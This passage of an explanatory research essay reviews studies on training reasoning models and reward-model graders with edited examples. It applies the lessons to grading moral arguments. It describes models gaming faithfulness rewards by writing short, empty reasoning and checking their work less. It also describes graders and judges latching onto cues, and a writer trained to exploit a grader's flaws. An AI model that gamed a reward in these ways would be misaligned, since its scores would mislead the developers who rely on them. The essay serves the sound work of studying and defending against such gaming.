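Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, trained models directly on this kind of test, using logic and number puzzles. They wanted the model's answers to depend on its written reasoning. Earlier researchers had measured this dependence by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, on the assumption that the answer should change if the reasoning mattered. Yu and colleagues added each measure to the usual reward for correct answers and trained a small Gemma 3 model:

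| Extra reward for a correct answer | Informative steps | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on new types of puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 1,890 | 41.8% |
| Cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 41% | 350 | 34.2% |
| Cutting it short makes the answer less probable | 31% | 316 | 34.2% |
| Reordering the steps makes the answer less probable | 54% | 1,762 | 46.8% |

Both rewards for sensitivity to cuts produced short, uninformative reasoning. Fewer than a third of responses from the models trained with them explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for the model trained on reordered steps. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a model that writes little of use is close to guessing, so its answer is likely to change wherever someone cuts the text.

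The reward for sensitivity to inserted mistakes had a different side effect, in that models showed fewer signs of checking their work. A model that catches an inserted mistake and keeps its answer loses this reward. After this training, 12% of responses contained signs of self-correction such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% under the ordinary reward. In a number game, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. Accuracy on new puzzles was 43.0%, slightly higher than under the ordinary reward, so checking only the answers would have missed the problem.

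Yu and colleagues propose shuffling the steps instead, which keeps all their content. If ℓ is the average log-probability that the untrained model assigns to the tokens of the answer, the score is

ℓ(answer, given the original order) − average ℓ(answer, given shuffled orders).

A high score means the order of the steps matters. To show that their measure is less affected by distractions, Yu and colleagues inserted a sentence that gave away the answer at different points in the reasoning. Their shuffling score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, while the score based on inserted mistakes ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. But the two scores are on different scales. The highest value is about 1.7 times the lowest for shuffling and 1.5 times for inserted mistakes, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor shuffling.

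The better accuracy is stronger evidence for the method, but the model also became more sycophantic, scoring 0.218 compared with 0.139 under the ordinary reward, and declined to answer unanswerable questions less often. Yu and colleagues suspect that these problems are inherent in making answers depend more on the reasoning, since the model then also follows bad reasoning through to its answer.

Shuffling the premises of most moral arguments wouldn't change how well they support the conclusion. P1 to P4, for example, support it equally well in any order, so reordering them is a control edit. The lesson about deletion does carry over. In the earlier credence example, deleting P2 lowers the unsure reader's credence in the conclusion by about 0.12 if the argument includes P4, but by 0.17 if it doesn't. A model rewarded for the size of the drop would therefore score higher by leaving out P4,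 even though P4 makes the argument stronger. Deletion tests should be used to check graders, and writers should not be rewarded for a large drop.

### Training graders on edited pairs

Developers can use edits more safely to train the grader, because it doesn't write the arguments and so can't make them emptier to pass. The grader can still learn the wrong lesson from the edits. Published results show several ways this happens, though these results all concern general answers or questions with known answers.

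The simplest approach trains a grader to ignore edits that shouldn't matter. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. They then tested it with 28 kinds of edit that should not change which of two answers is better, such as typing errors and extra quotation marks. The table compares its accuracy with that of a reward model trained in the standard way:

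| Material | Unedited text, standard | Unedited text, paraphrase-trained | Edited text, standard | Edited text, paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Some of the benefit carried over to edits not used in training. On chat, edits other than paraphrases lowered the standard model's accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and the new model's by 8.3. But the new model was less accurate on unedited text in every category, which makes its drops look smaller. On safety questions it was less accurate on both edited and unedited text, so its smaller drop there is not an improvement.

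Training on paraphrases alone also gives a grader no practice at noticing a missing premise. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined edits that should change the score with pairs that should tie. A language model identified qualities that mattered for each answer, such as factual accuracy, and wrote versions that were better or worse in one respect. To make the ties, the researchers attached two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither was any use. For a pair whose scores differ by Δ, the training penalty was

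−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ).

The penalty is smallest, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that compares answers in pairs reached 87.8% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training. It also did better than the earlier methods on 21 of the 23 kinds of edit in Wu and colleagues' test, none of which it had trained on. But its accuracy was still about a fifth lower on the edited text than on the original.

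The same design could work for moral arguments. The grader would learn to prefer the full egg argument to the version without P2. It would also learn to score the two sets of premises equally when the conclusion is "The library should open on Sundays", because neither set supports that conclusion. A grader that merely preferred the longer argument would get the second pair wrong.

### Learning to distrust a cue

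Edited pairs can also replace one shortcut with its opposite. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested judges with 12 kinds of misleading cue, including citations, confident wording and claims that most people prefer the worse answer. They added pairs containing these cues to several judges' training data. For one judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, cues turned 10.8% of correct choices into errors, compared with 20.7% after the same training without those pairs.

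Their accuracy figures contain a warning, though:

| Judge | Training | Accuracy without added cues | Accuracy with misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen LLM judge | Ordinary pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen LLM judge | Cue pairs added | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Llama reward model | Ordinary pairs | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama reward model | Cue pairs added | 77.2% | 83.7% |

A judge that ignored the cues should be about equally accurate with and without them. These judges were more accurate when misleading cues were added, which suggests that they had learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer. The training rewarded this rule because most kinds of cue appeared only in the worse answers. The rewriting may also have made the better answers easier to recognize, but ordinary judges did worse on the same pairs. *RewardExplainer* (2026) similarly finds the cues that a reward model favors and writes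 them into the rejected answers, so it may carry the same risk.

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on multiple-choice questions accompanied by claims such as "90% of people choose" a certain option. When the claimed majority was always wrong in training, the model learned to resist it, but also kept its choice less often when the majority was right (71.2% of the time, down from 90.4%). When the majority was right half the time in training, so that the claim didn't predict whether the option was correct, the model kept its choice 89.7% of the time when the majority was right and 80.0% when it was wrong.

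Training pairs for a grader of moral arguments need the same balance. If the worse argument is always the one that lost a sentence, the grader can learn to prefer whichever argument has more sentences. Some pairs should therefore compare the complete argument from P1 to P3 with a longer one that lacks P2 but includes several asides. Edited pairs should also remain a minority of the training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained the Qwen judge on as many cue pairs as ordinary ones, its agreement with human preferences on one general test fell from 61.6% to 53.2%. With one cue pair for every four ordinary pairs, it was 60.7%.

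### Keeping some edits out of training

A grader trained on premise deletions may do well on new deletions because it has learned to detect the gaps they leave. The tester should therefore reserve some types of edit for testing. For example, developers could train on deletions and paraphrases, and the tester could reserve weakened premises, widened conclusions and swaps such as "delays" for "suffering" in P2. A swap removes the support without leaving a gap, so a grader that had learned only to spot missing sentences would fail.

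Wang and colleagues' results show why it takes more than one type. They trained only on false majorities, then measured accuracy on 432 questions from other subjects:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False majority, used in training | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Distracting information | 45.9% | 85.0% |
| False authority | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Correct option in second place | 47.7% | 40.9% |

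The gain on false authority was small enough to be chance, and the model did worse when the correct option came second. A tester who held out only distracting information would have missed both results and concluded that resistance carries over extremely well. False authority seems more like a false majority than distracting information does, yet it showed the smaller gain, so similarity between edits is a poor guide to which gains will transfer.

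The model may have learned to ignore whatever followed the answer options, which would explain part of the pattern. Wang and colleagues note that the false majorities and the distractions both came after the options, while the claims of authority were attached to an option. Held-out edits of moral arguments can also share cues such as position with the training edits, particularly if the same language model wrote both, so the tester should use a different writer for each set.

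The tester should hold out topics as well. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), nearly all trained judges did worse on questions outside their training, even when the same model had written the answers. A grader trained on fifty versions of the egg argument should be tested on arguments about promises or punishment. The number of criteria in the instructions can matter too. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges often report a violation when they check one rule but miss it when they check dozens together. A grader trained to answer a single question about support may likewise overlook a missing premise when support is one of fifteen criteria.

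Held-out edits become less useful as a test if developers repeatedly use them to choose between graders. Suppose ten graders are equally good, but their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best result will be about 3 points too high on average, so a developer who picks that grader will overestimate how good it is. The final test needs edits that were not used to choose the grader.

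A tester also can't hold out a type of edit that nobody has thought of. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that corrections aimed at a specific bias can be competitive if developers know the bias in advance, but that developers usually don't know which bias a model will exploit.

Old test results can also become misleading as a grader changes. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) made superficial edits to the preferred answers in a training set and gave less weight to examples where the edits moved the reward model's scores a lot. Accuracy on a general test rose from 69.0% to 73.1% with repeated measurements throughout training, but fell to 66.4% with a single measurement before training, apparently because the early measurements picked out the wrong examples.

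A fresh set of held-out edits could still miss the flaw in the grader that rewards "must" if the tester made them all from ordinary arguments. To find it, the tester should train a writer against the grader, collect the writer's highest-scoring arguments and delete premises from those. People would need to check these edits too, since the writer may have learned to repeat its principles or leave them out. If the developers then correct the grader and retrain the writer, the tester has to repeat the test on the new arguments.
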